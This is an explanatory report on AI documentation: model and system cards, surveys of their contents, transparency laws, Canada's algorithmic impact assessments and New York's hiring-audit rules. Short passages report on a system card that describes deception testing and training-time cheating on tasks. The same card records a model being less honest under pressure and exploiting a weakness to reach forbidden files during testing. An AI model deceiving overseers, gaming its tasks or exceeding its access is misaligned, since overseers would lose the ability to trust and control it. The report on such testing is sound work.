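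The card begins with *model details*: who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions. *Intended use* lists the tasks and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they advise against. *Factors* are whatever might change how well the model works, including groups of people, equipment and surroundings. A face detector, for example, may fail with a poor camera or in a dim room. Under *metrics*, developers explain which errors they count and why. In surveillance, the police may worry most about missing a suspect, while everyone else worries about a false match.

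*Evaluation data* and *training data* describe the examples used to test and build the model. Mitchell and colleagues expected some companies to keep their training data secret, and asked them to disclose at least how it was distributed across groups. The test results go under *quantitative analyses*. *Ethical considerations* covers matters such as sensitive data and risks to life, and *caveats and recommendations* covers remaining concerns, such as a group missing from the tests.

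The most important demand was that developers break down results by each relevant group and by combinations of groups, because the figures for single groups can still hide a serious failure. Suppose developers test a smile detector on 1,000 photographs, of which 300 show younger men, 400 younger women, 250 older women and 50 older men. The program makes mistakes on 2 percent of the photographs in each of the first three groups, or 19 in all, and on 40 percent of those of older men, or 20. The overall error rate is only 3.9 percent. The rate is 7.4 percent for all men and 8.3 percent for all older people, and neither figure looks alarming. The 40 percent error rate appears only when older men are reported separately.

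Mitchell and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they filled in a sample card for a real smile detector. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Their other sample card compared two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better.

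*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the sections of a model card as a way to encourage developers to work more responsibly. To fill in the row for older men, for example, a developer must first find photographs of older men. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results. They also recommended outside audits.

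### From model cards to system cards

A model card describes only the model, but people usually use a larger product built around it. In a chatbot, a filter may block the model's answer and hidden instructions may change its tone. In 2022 researchers at Meta proposed "system-level transparency", which would document the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits this proposal with formalising the system card.

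Meta wrote its system cards for ordinary users. Its 22 cards explain, for example, how Instagram ranks short videos and what users can do to change their recommendations. OpenAI used the same name for a document about risk, its April 2022 card for the image generator DALL·E 2, which drew on both model cards and system cards. OpenAI covered bias prominently in the card, reporting, for instance, that requests for a builder produced pictures of men and requests for a flight attendant produced pictures of women.

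The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was about 60 pages long. It listed bias as one of a dozen risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and economic disruption. More than 50 outside experts had helped test the model, and an independent group had checked whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Within a year, the main focus of OpenAI's cards had shifted from biased images of women to the harm people might do with a model's help.

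Names remain inconsistent. Google still calls its documents model cards, and Microsoft's Transparency Notes do much the same job for its Copilot products.

By 2026 model cards had become very long. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026). The card disclosed, surprisingly, that Anthropic had begun to limit the model's effectiveness when someone asked for help building advanced language models. A developer whose results suddenly got worse would want to know that. In 2019 this would have belonged under *intended use*, near the top of a two-page card. Even a reviewer who regularly reads these documents wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a reader has to skip parts of a card this long.

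Companies have responded by writing summaries. Anthropic (2026) offers condensed tables for its models, and OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside the full card for GPT-6 Astra in September. These summaries are short, like the earlier model cards, but they serve as guides to the full cards and have different priorities from the earlier ones. OpenAI's overview begins by reporting that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

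The long cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) dated its revisions to the Astra card, and within four weeks it had added results from updated alignment evaluations and an appendix on its Dots agents. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview to match the latest version of an outside group's findings. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to update the card with every new model release, and large companies now do more than that.

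### A card of September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted users. All nine of the 2019 headings have some counterpart in the document, though few of them still appear as headings.

| 2019 heading | Counterpart in September 2026 | Change |
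|---|---|---|
| Model details | Part of a three-page introduction, without the model's size or architecture | Shrank |
| Intended use | A reference to a separate usage policy, and the division between Fable and Mythos | Mostly moved elsewhere |
| Factors | Social groups and languages, within particular tests | Lost its own section |
| Metrics | Explanations within each test | Lost its own section |
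| Evaluation data | Separate subsections for dozens of tests | Grew |
| Training data | A short description of broad sources | Shrank |
| Quantitative analyses | Most of the document, with few sections on groups of people | Grew and changed subject |
| Ethical considerations | Tests on harmful requests, child safety and mental health | Grew into tests |
| Caveats and recommendations | Discussions of blind spots and reliability | Spread through the document |

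The description of training data shrank most noticeably. Anthropic says it used publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, but it does not give the distribution of groups that Mitchell and colleagues considered the minimum. For the earlier Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The September card's seven-page "training data review" covers the model's behavior during training, including whether it cheated on tasks or showed awareness of being graded, rather than the data itself.

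According to the contents page, the main tests and assessments take up 192 pages, from page 14 to page 205. Three sections fill 94 of these pages, almost half. The section on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has 31 pages and covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model. The section on cyber capabilities and safeguards has 14. A separate alignment assessment, which looks for deception and attempts to evade oversight, among other behaviour, has 49.

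"Bias and integrity" fills seven pages, or less than 4 percent of the document. About two of them cover political even-handedness, three cover social stereotypes and two cover elections. Catastrophic risk gets about six times as much space as bias if the alignment assessment is left out, and 13 times as much if it is included. Page counts are a crude measure, since a bias test may need one chart while an alignment assessment needs many examples, but page layout alone does not explain a difference this large.

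The bias section has not become shorter, however. It took up five pages in Anthropic's cards for both Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Opus 4.8. Both versions also covered political bias and stereotypes. Bias takes up a smaller share of the document because other sections are much longer, including some with no 2019 equivalent. The September card, for example, has 13 pages on the safety of agents and 27 on the model's own possible welfare.

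The stereotype test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses questions that could lead a model to answer from prejudice. A question might mention an older and a younger customer at a repair shop and ask which of them is bad with computers. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The test is useful, but its groups are characters in questions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted the 2019 card to report how well a model worked for real people in different groups. A model could pass the test and still give worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Two pages comparing results across languages are closer to the original idea.

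Anthropic's card is far from the worst case. According to *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 report also mentions an evaluation on this benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Pro card gives more prominence to safety and review processes, and DeepSeek's report on its third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

### What surveys of cards have found

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined Hugging Face as it stood on 1 October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

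Much of the documentation contained little information. The researchers used keywords to identify sections and found one on training in 74.3 percent of cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4 percent and one on evaluation in 15.4 percent. Of the evaluation sections, 26.9 percent contained results, so only about 4 percent of all cards had an evaluation section with results. These results tended to be averages for a whole test set, which can hide errors like those on older men in the smile detector example.

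Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better. They averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and 47 percent had an evaluation section. But the share of cards with sections on evaluation, limitations and several other subjects was falling.

Sections on environmental impact were an exception. Only 2 percent of cards had one, but the share was rising because software that builds models had started to write the section automatically. About 85 percent of these sections came from such tools. Developers who would not calculate their carbon emissions themselves were apparently willing to publish a figure that software produced.

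Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had very short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, based on the three weeks before and after the change. This gives developers a selfish reason to write cards. It doesn't show that anyone used the models more responsibly, since people can read a warning, download the model and ignore the warning.

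Hugging Face had grown to more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that more than half of its repositories had incomplete documentation.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents for five frontier models: Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, and even licence information appeared under eight. A reader comparing two models might therefore have to read both documents in full, which a standard form is partly meant to avoid.

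More than 90 percent of the 100 cards covered architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 60 percent mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. The 60 percent figure is not evidence that coverage of bias has improved since 2022, because Liang and colleagues counted sections in every card on the site, while Mamirov and colleagues looked for topics in a small, deliberately varied sample.

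Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models. The largest gap was in tests for deception, which were worth up to four points per model. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 possible points. They also lost 124 out of 200 for documentation of hallucinations and 116 for child safety. The exercise cost less than $3, so researchers could easily repeat it every month. But the scores measure whether a company has described a test in detail, so a company could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly.

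The scoring scheme is evidence of how priorities have changed. It awards up to 3 points out of 100 for fairness and bias, 5 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 5 for cyber risk. Mitchell and colleagues had made results for different groups the central part of the card. By 2025, independent researchers who wanted to improve model documentation gave these results less weight than the model's architecture, which was worth 4 points.

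The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is broader in scope. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of a model after release. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score of 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had made the indicators more demanding and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so individual companies changed less than the fall suggests. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

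IBM scored highest, with 95. It did not compete to build frontier models, so it may have had less to lose by describing its own. xAI and Midjourney, an image generation company, tied for last with 14. Yet xAI was among the top scorers in the study by Mamirov and colleagues, with about 80 percent. The two projects examined different xAI models, but their scoring criteria probably explain much of the gap. A company that publishes detailed safety tests but reveals little about its data can score well in one study and badly in the other, and frontier model cards have moved roughly toward that combination.

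Smaller developers often leave out safety tests too. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a standard summary for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. They found scores on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, but no safety evaluation or outside risk assessment.

Software that writes the cards will not solve this problem, because it can collect scattered facts about a model but can't report the results of a bias test that nobody ran. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,541 sets of papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages, and had three language models draft model and dataset cards from them. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the documents contained so little about them.

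### Late and missing cards

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and five other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Some reports were late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI gave paying users access to its deep research agent on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its card in August, apparently without explaining the delay.

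People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks without its model card. Google's reason for the delay resembles Microsoft's defence of its early Bing trials. An experimental model can give the same dangerous or prejudiced answer as a finished one, although its card may soon be out of date.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That reasoning makes some sense if the card is meant to warn of catastrophic risk, because a less capable model is unlikely to create a danger that a stronger one did not. It makes much less sense for a card meant to reveal unequal performance, because errors can matter to the people in the photographs even when the model is far from the frontier, as the smile detector of 2018 was.

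Mamirov and colleagues suggest more general reasons for poor documentation. A good card takes time and requires engineers, safety staff and communications staff to work together, and it may help competitors by revealing how a company trained its model. Outsiders could not easily check whether a card was complete, so the penalty for leaving something out was small.

### How laws adopted the form

Legislators have started to require such documents. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on matters such as the architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. Where applicable, the documentation must also describe methods for detecting bias in the data. Regulators can ask for it, and businesses that build products on the model receive a version of it. Developers must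 also publish a summary of the training content.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 includes a standard form for the technical documentation. Several 2019 headings that now get less space in public model cards are therefore still in use, but in files most people cannot read.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. A company that follows the code's safety chapter sends a model report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release, and publishes a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. The European Commission has been able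 to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report before or at release, with basic facts such as the intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law allows developers to publish this information in a system card or model card, so it made an existing practice mandatory. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

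This would make some of the delays of 2025 riskier for companies. The law sets a threshold for what counts as a frontier model, so a developer can no longer decide that for itself. It could still argue that an early release is exempt, because the law excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought its disclosure rules close to California's. The act also requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. As of early December 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

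Anthropic's September card refers to a compliance framework that covers both the EU code and California's law. Legal duties give the company a good reason to keep its long sections on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but much less reason to keep the section on bias. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that unfairly rejects thousands of loan applicants, one at a time, would not meet that definition.

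EU lawmakers did adopt the 2019 demand for results by group, but in another part of the AI Act. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must document accuracy for the specific groups the system will be used on. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them. If they take effect as written, Mitchell and colleagues' main idea will become law for the kind of application that originally concerned them.

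### Adaptation and the proposal for fairness cards

The original 2019 proposal allowed developers to tailor the headings to the model and its users, which lends some support to the view that the model card succeeded by adapting. Dhar and colleagues point out that the proposal came before general-purpose models and has no dedicated section for safety evaluations. It also doesn't call for developers to record the exact prompts used to produce each score, although a small change in wording can alter the result. Developers of general-purpose models can't choose all the relevant groups and errors in advance because they don't know most of the models' uses.

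Developers have also kept, and probably strengthened, the practice of publishing unwelcome results. Anthropic disclosed in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. It also reported that during an outside test, the model had exploited a weakness to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low".

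But a system card cannot help people harmed by a model to understand it and seek a remedy, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would. Anthropic's card describes the model's ability to exploit software at length, but a woman who suspects that a chatbot-based hiring tool treated her unfairly will learn almost nothing from it about how the model ranks applicants like her. The company that built the hiring tool could measure this, but the card gives it little to start from.

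Vladimirova and colleagues at Criteo, an advertising technology company, want to fill the gap with a separate "fairness card". Their main complaint is that bias results for generative models depend too much on how researchers run the test. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the type of text, the wording and the settings, and counted words associated with stereotypes.

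The rate of such words exceeded 5 percent for all four groups when the model continued a story, but stayed below 5 percent for all of them when it wrote a memo for a human resources department. An auditor could therefore honestly report a problem with every group or with none, depending on the task. The experiment used one small model and a simple word count, so it can't show how large the problem is in frontier models, but it does show why a single bias score in a system card may mean very little.

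A fairness card would list the types of prompt, the groups and combinations tested, the number of answers and the scoring method. It would also report refusals, because an auditor who deletes them will miss the unfairness of a chatbot that discusses the history of one religion but declines to discuss that of another. Vladimirova and colleagues say they would consider the card less urgent if large studies found that fairness results stayed the same across different prompts and scoring methods, and that refusals did not disadvantage particular groups.

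The proposal fixes a weakness in the 2019 form, which called for comparisons between groups but was not designed for models that write a different answer each time. It would also revive the part of the form that has declined most. Judging by the September 2026 card, developers have repurposed the model card for catastrophic risk and kept a small version of its original function, much less than Mitchell and colleagues asked for.

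If bias were covered in a separate document, a company might feel free to drop the subject from its main card, and no law would oblige it to publish the other one. The history of Hugging Face suggests that appealing to developers' consciences would have limited effect. Software that ran the fairness tests and wrote up the results by default would probably do more, since most of the environmental sections were produced that way.

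## Impact assessments: laws, registers and compliance studies

Canada has required its federal agencies to carry out algorithmic impact assessments under a directive that took effect in 2019, whereas no law obliges a company to publish a fairness card. The assessments start from a decision about people, such as who gets a visa, rather than from a model, as model cards do, and this has kept them close to their original subject. Canada's questionnaire has grown by a quarter, and many of the newer questions concern discrimination and disability. It is less clear how many departments complete an assessment when they should, or change anything as a result.

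### The 2018 proposal and its models

In April 2018 Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies that buy or build software to help make decisions about people. An agency would publish a list of its current and planned systems, with its own assessment of how each might affect fairness. Outside researchers could examine the systems, and the public could comment before the agency bought anything. People who thought an assessment inadequate could challenge it.

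Much of this came from environmental law. Since 1970 a US federal agency that wants to build a dam, for example, has had to publish the likely effects, compare alternatives and respond to comments. The agency may still build a harmful dam. But opponents can sue if it skipped a step, and a judge can halt the work until the agency has done the assessment properly.

In privacy impact assessments, another of the proposal's models, officials write down what personal data a system will use and how they will protect it, often without consulting outsiders. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* also lists equality assessments as a precursor.

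An impact assessment can be analytically sound and still lack the features that make environmental reviews effective. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) divides the method into components, ending with "Harms and Redress", and describes how each can fail. An agency could study a benefits program carefully and still leave people it wrongly refuses with no remedy.

### How Canada scores a system

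Canadian officials were designing their own version in the same year. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper proposing the tool, cited a May 2018 Ipsos poll in which only 30 percent of Canadians thought it acceptable for algorithms to decide who could get government support such as employment insurance. Part of its case for the tool was that efficient software would be of little use without public trust.

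The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment used in one. It therefore covers a program that sorts visa applications for an officer, even if the officer makes every decision. It does not cover systems in a test environment.

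Officials answer the questions twice, at the beginning of the design phase and again just before launch. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last revised in May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Two areas, the data a system uses and its effects on people, account for 107 of those points.

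The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80 percent of those points, officials deduct 15 percent from its raw impact score; otherwise, the score stays the same. They then divide the result by 169 to find the impact level. The duties in this table are from the text of the directive that followed its third review, in 2023.

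| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system may | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may | Written documentation | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person must | Documentation and courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person must | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

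The directive adds other duties as the level rises. At level II, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and at level IV at least two must, unless the department publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Departments must tell clients in plain language that they use automation. At the higher levels, they must also explain a refusal to the person concerned. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the human decision at levels III and IV as required.

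Suppose the immigration department plans a program to sort applications, and the department's answers give it a raw score of 90. That is 53 percent of 169, which puts the program at level III. The deduction requires 80 percent of the mitigation points, or 61.6, so the department needs 62. With 61 points, the score stays at 90, a person must make each final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system. With 62, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is level II. The program may then decide applications by itself, and the directive does not require anyone's approval.

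One extra point, perhaps for a better audit trail, could therefore remove both the human decision-maker and the approval. The deduction can have this effect when the raw score is between about 87 and 99. It gives a department a reason to add a useful safeguard, but also a reason to score itself generously.

One of the instructions makes generous marking easier by telling officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because officials get no credit for a safeguard they cannot confirm, but it also means that an unknown risk gets the lowest risk score.

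### The fourth review

The Secretariat took comments for its fourth review of the directive until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish the result that spring, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. An edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from before the changes had 51 risk questions, worth 126 points, and 34 mitigation questions, worth 46 points.

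The growth was uneven. Questions about the algorithm increased from two to nine, and points for consulting people increased from two to ten. A section about the system itself went from one question and no points to nine questions and 17 points.

Under the new wording in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials must state whether they have checked for proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. They must also state whether they have tested how well the system works for people of different genders, ages, races and disabilities, including combinations of these, and whether any difference they find is justified. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from model cards, and more than the frontier developers' cards now offer.

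Other questions cover barriers for disabled people and the environmental impact of running the system. Officials can answer "unsure" when the form asks about bias in the training data, but they must then explain why, which partly fixes the rule about unknown answers. Departments must now also approve their updated assessments on a schedule. The earlier directive only required them to review and update the assessments.

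The revised questionnaire barely covers large language models. One question is whether the model is "generative", but the examples given are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, statistical methods much older than chatbots. The risk questions cover what the system will decide and for whom, but not what else the underlying model could do.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) urged the review to go further and make safety cases mandatory, citing the standards of nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The tool's mitigation headings in 2026 do not include one. Canada extended its institution along the original lines and did not repurpose it for catastrophic risk.

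### Published assessments and the AI register

Compliance started slowly. Research Money reported in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* that the Globe and Mail had found only one assessment early in the directive's life, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* that departments had published 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half concerned the immigration department, and others came from the transport and veterans' departments and the federal police.

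Departments have published more impact assessments since then. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has one from August 2025 for the use of face recognition in the passport program. No newer total seems to have appeared, so 22 is the minimum number as of December 2026.

In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems, which can be used to see how much the assessments might not cover. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 institutions, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Eighty-six percent of the systems were for internal use.

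Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5 percent, but this is not a compliance rate, because about 44 percent of the registered systems were still in development and many others, such as tools for legal research, make no decision about a client. Still, 21.4 percent (about 88 systems) use personal information, and some of them clearly influence decisions. One picks out details in employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and another marks "areas of concern" in security screening at the border.

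An outsider cannot tell from the register which of these systems need an assessment or have one. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa asked the government to add links to the assessments, and noted that they are supposed to be published on the open data portal "and some are". Marking entries "assessment required, not yet published" where that applies would help even more than links. The government promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

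Coverage is thinnest outside immigration, and the existing entries are often incomplete. Das and colleagues found that nearly a quarter did not specify their data, and that few explained how employees learn to recognise the system's mistakes. They studied only the descriptions, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it.

### European and other North American rules

The European Union's AI Act contains the most ambitious impact assessment requirement outside Canada. Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The same rule applies to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do about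 it. They must then notify a national authority, but do not need its permission.

This duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it weeks beforehand. Parliament approved the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date for the uses Article 27 mainly covers is 2 December 2027. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay to sustained pressure from industry and doubts about whether the EU could publish its guidance in time. The EU did not grant developers of frontier models a similar delay for their own duties under the Act.

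Dutch authorities had already piloted a similar assessment, and the Government of the Netherlands (2024) then recommended that public bodies share their results, since several municipalities may use the same algorithm. It also recommended clarifying how the Dutch form relates to Article 27 and to the other assessments officials must complete. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, wanted the people affected to take part in the assessment, which the Act encourages but does not require.

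In the United States, Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required companies to assess, at least once a year, AI used in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026 while they argued over a narrower version, and the state has since moved towards lighter duties to notify people and explain decisions. Outsiders would have learned little about compliance even under the original law, because companies would have had to show their assessments to the attorney general only on request.

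In a March 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to complete impact assessments for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the assessment for what it called "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. The administration repealed much of its predecessor's AI policy, so its decision to keep the assessments suggests that they had become routine, or at least that nobody objected to them enough to remove them.

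Some American laws regulate AI without requiring impact assessments. Since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A rejected applicant there may have a legal claim without first finding an assessment.

### Compliance with New York City's bias audits

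New York City took a narrower approach with Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

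Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" for each racial and gender group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it may risk a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

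The best-known compliance study is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. They had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, each under 5 percent of the total. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers make that decision themselves, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. An employer with a bad audit result could decide that its recruiters had not relied on the tool enough for the law to apply, and then publish no audit. This might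 also explain why the published ratios look so good.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were unconfirmed and the companies too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the findings show that some of the silence the students encountered was probably non-compliance.

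The city department had the most trouble finding employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the city council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

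New York's oversight of its own agencies has a similar weakness. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting or greater use of AI, and the city would have to search for unreported tools to find out which.

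### Impact assessments before the launch of Gemini

Microsoft requires its product teams to complete impact assessments, and Google DeepMind carried them out on its Gemini models before their launch in December 2023. The Gemini case is the best evidence that impact assessments have been used in work on catastrophic risk.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the laboratory used these assessments. While a model was still in development, staff tried to foresee the harms it might cause and used the results to decide what to measure. They then wrote rules for the model's behaviour on subjects such as child safety, hate speech and fairness, and developers tested successive versions against those rules. Before a release decision, evaluators ran separate "assurance" tests with prompts the developers had not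 seen, so that the developers could not train the model to pass them.

Google's first technical report on Gemini, from 2023, lists representation and inclusivity, cybersecurity, and biological risk among the areas the impact assessments focused on. The same assessments therefore covered the main concern of the older fairness teams and two of the dangers that now dominate frontier safety work.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that this was natural because the people who study bias and those who study weapons need much the same methods. Their research on likely harms drew on both literatures. They were describing their own employer's process, however, and the company did not fully merge the two kinds of work. By April 2024 it had an AGI Safety Council for extreme risks, separate from its Responsibility and Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human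 abilities across most tasks.)

Google DeepMind used impact assessments in its catastrophic-risk work to choose tests. Nothing in the account suggests that a particular finding in an assessment would by itself have delayed the launch. In May 2024, the laboratory introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy intended to delay launches when particular findings arise.

### Comparison with frontier safety frameworks

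Canada's directive and a frontier safety framework such as Microsoft's both sort systems into levels and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. Canadian officials assess a particular use, so if two departments adopted the same language model, one to rank visa applications and the other to calculate benefits, each would need its own assessment. A third department that used the model only to draft memos would need none. A frontier developer instead assesses the model itself, before most of its uses exist, and looks for abilities that customers may never want.

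The choice of people to consult follows from this. Canadian departments must involve their lawyers and, for all but the lowest impact level, expert reviewers. They also earn credit on the questionnaire for consulting clients, trade unions or Indigenous organisations. Frontier developers consult specialists in weapons and computer security. A benefits office can find the people who depend on it, but almost anyone could be a victim of an engineered pandemic, so a developer has no obvious group to invite. That difficulty is a weaker excuse for leaving the public out of a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

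In Canada, officials must complete an assessment when they plan to automate a decision, and their answers determine the safeguards. Under a frontier framework, test results determine the safeguards. The frontier method is better in this respect because a test can surprise the people who run it, while a questionnaire mostly records what the people answering it already believe. Canada does require tests for bias before launch, but an unfavourable result does not automatically raise the system's impact level.

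Canada has a stronger rule on refusal than Microsoft. A level IV system in Canada needs approval from the Treasury Board, which is outside the department that wants the system, while Microsoft's own executives make the final decision on a frontier model. But levels I and II in Canada need no approval, and departments calculate their own scores, so they have some influence over whether a system needs approval at all.

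These similarities do not show that one method came from the other. That would require evidence that people, texts or procedures passed between them, and there is some at Google DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, a senior author of the 2024 report on evaluations, helped introduce the Frontier Safety Framework a month later, and the laboratory had used impact assessments to look for biological and cyber risks.

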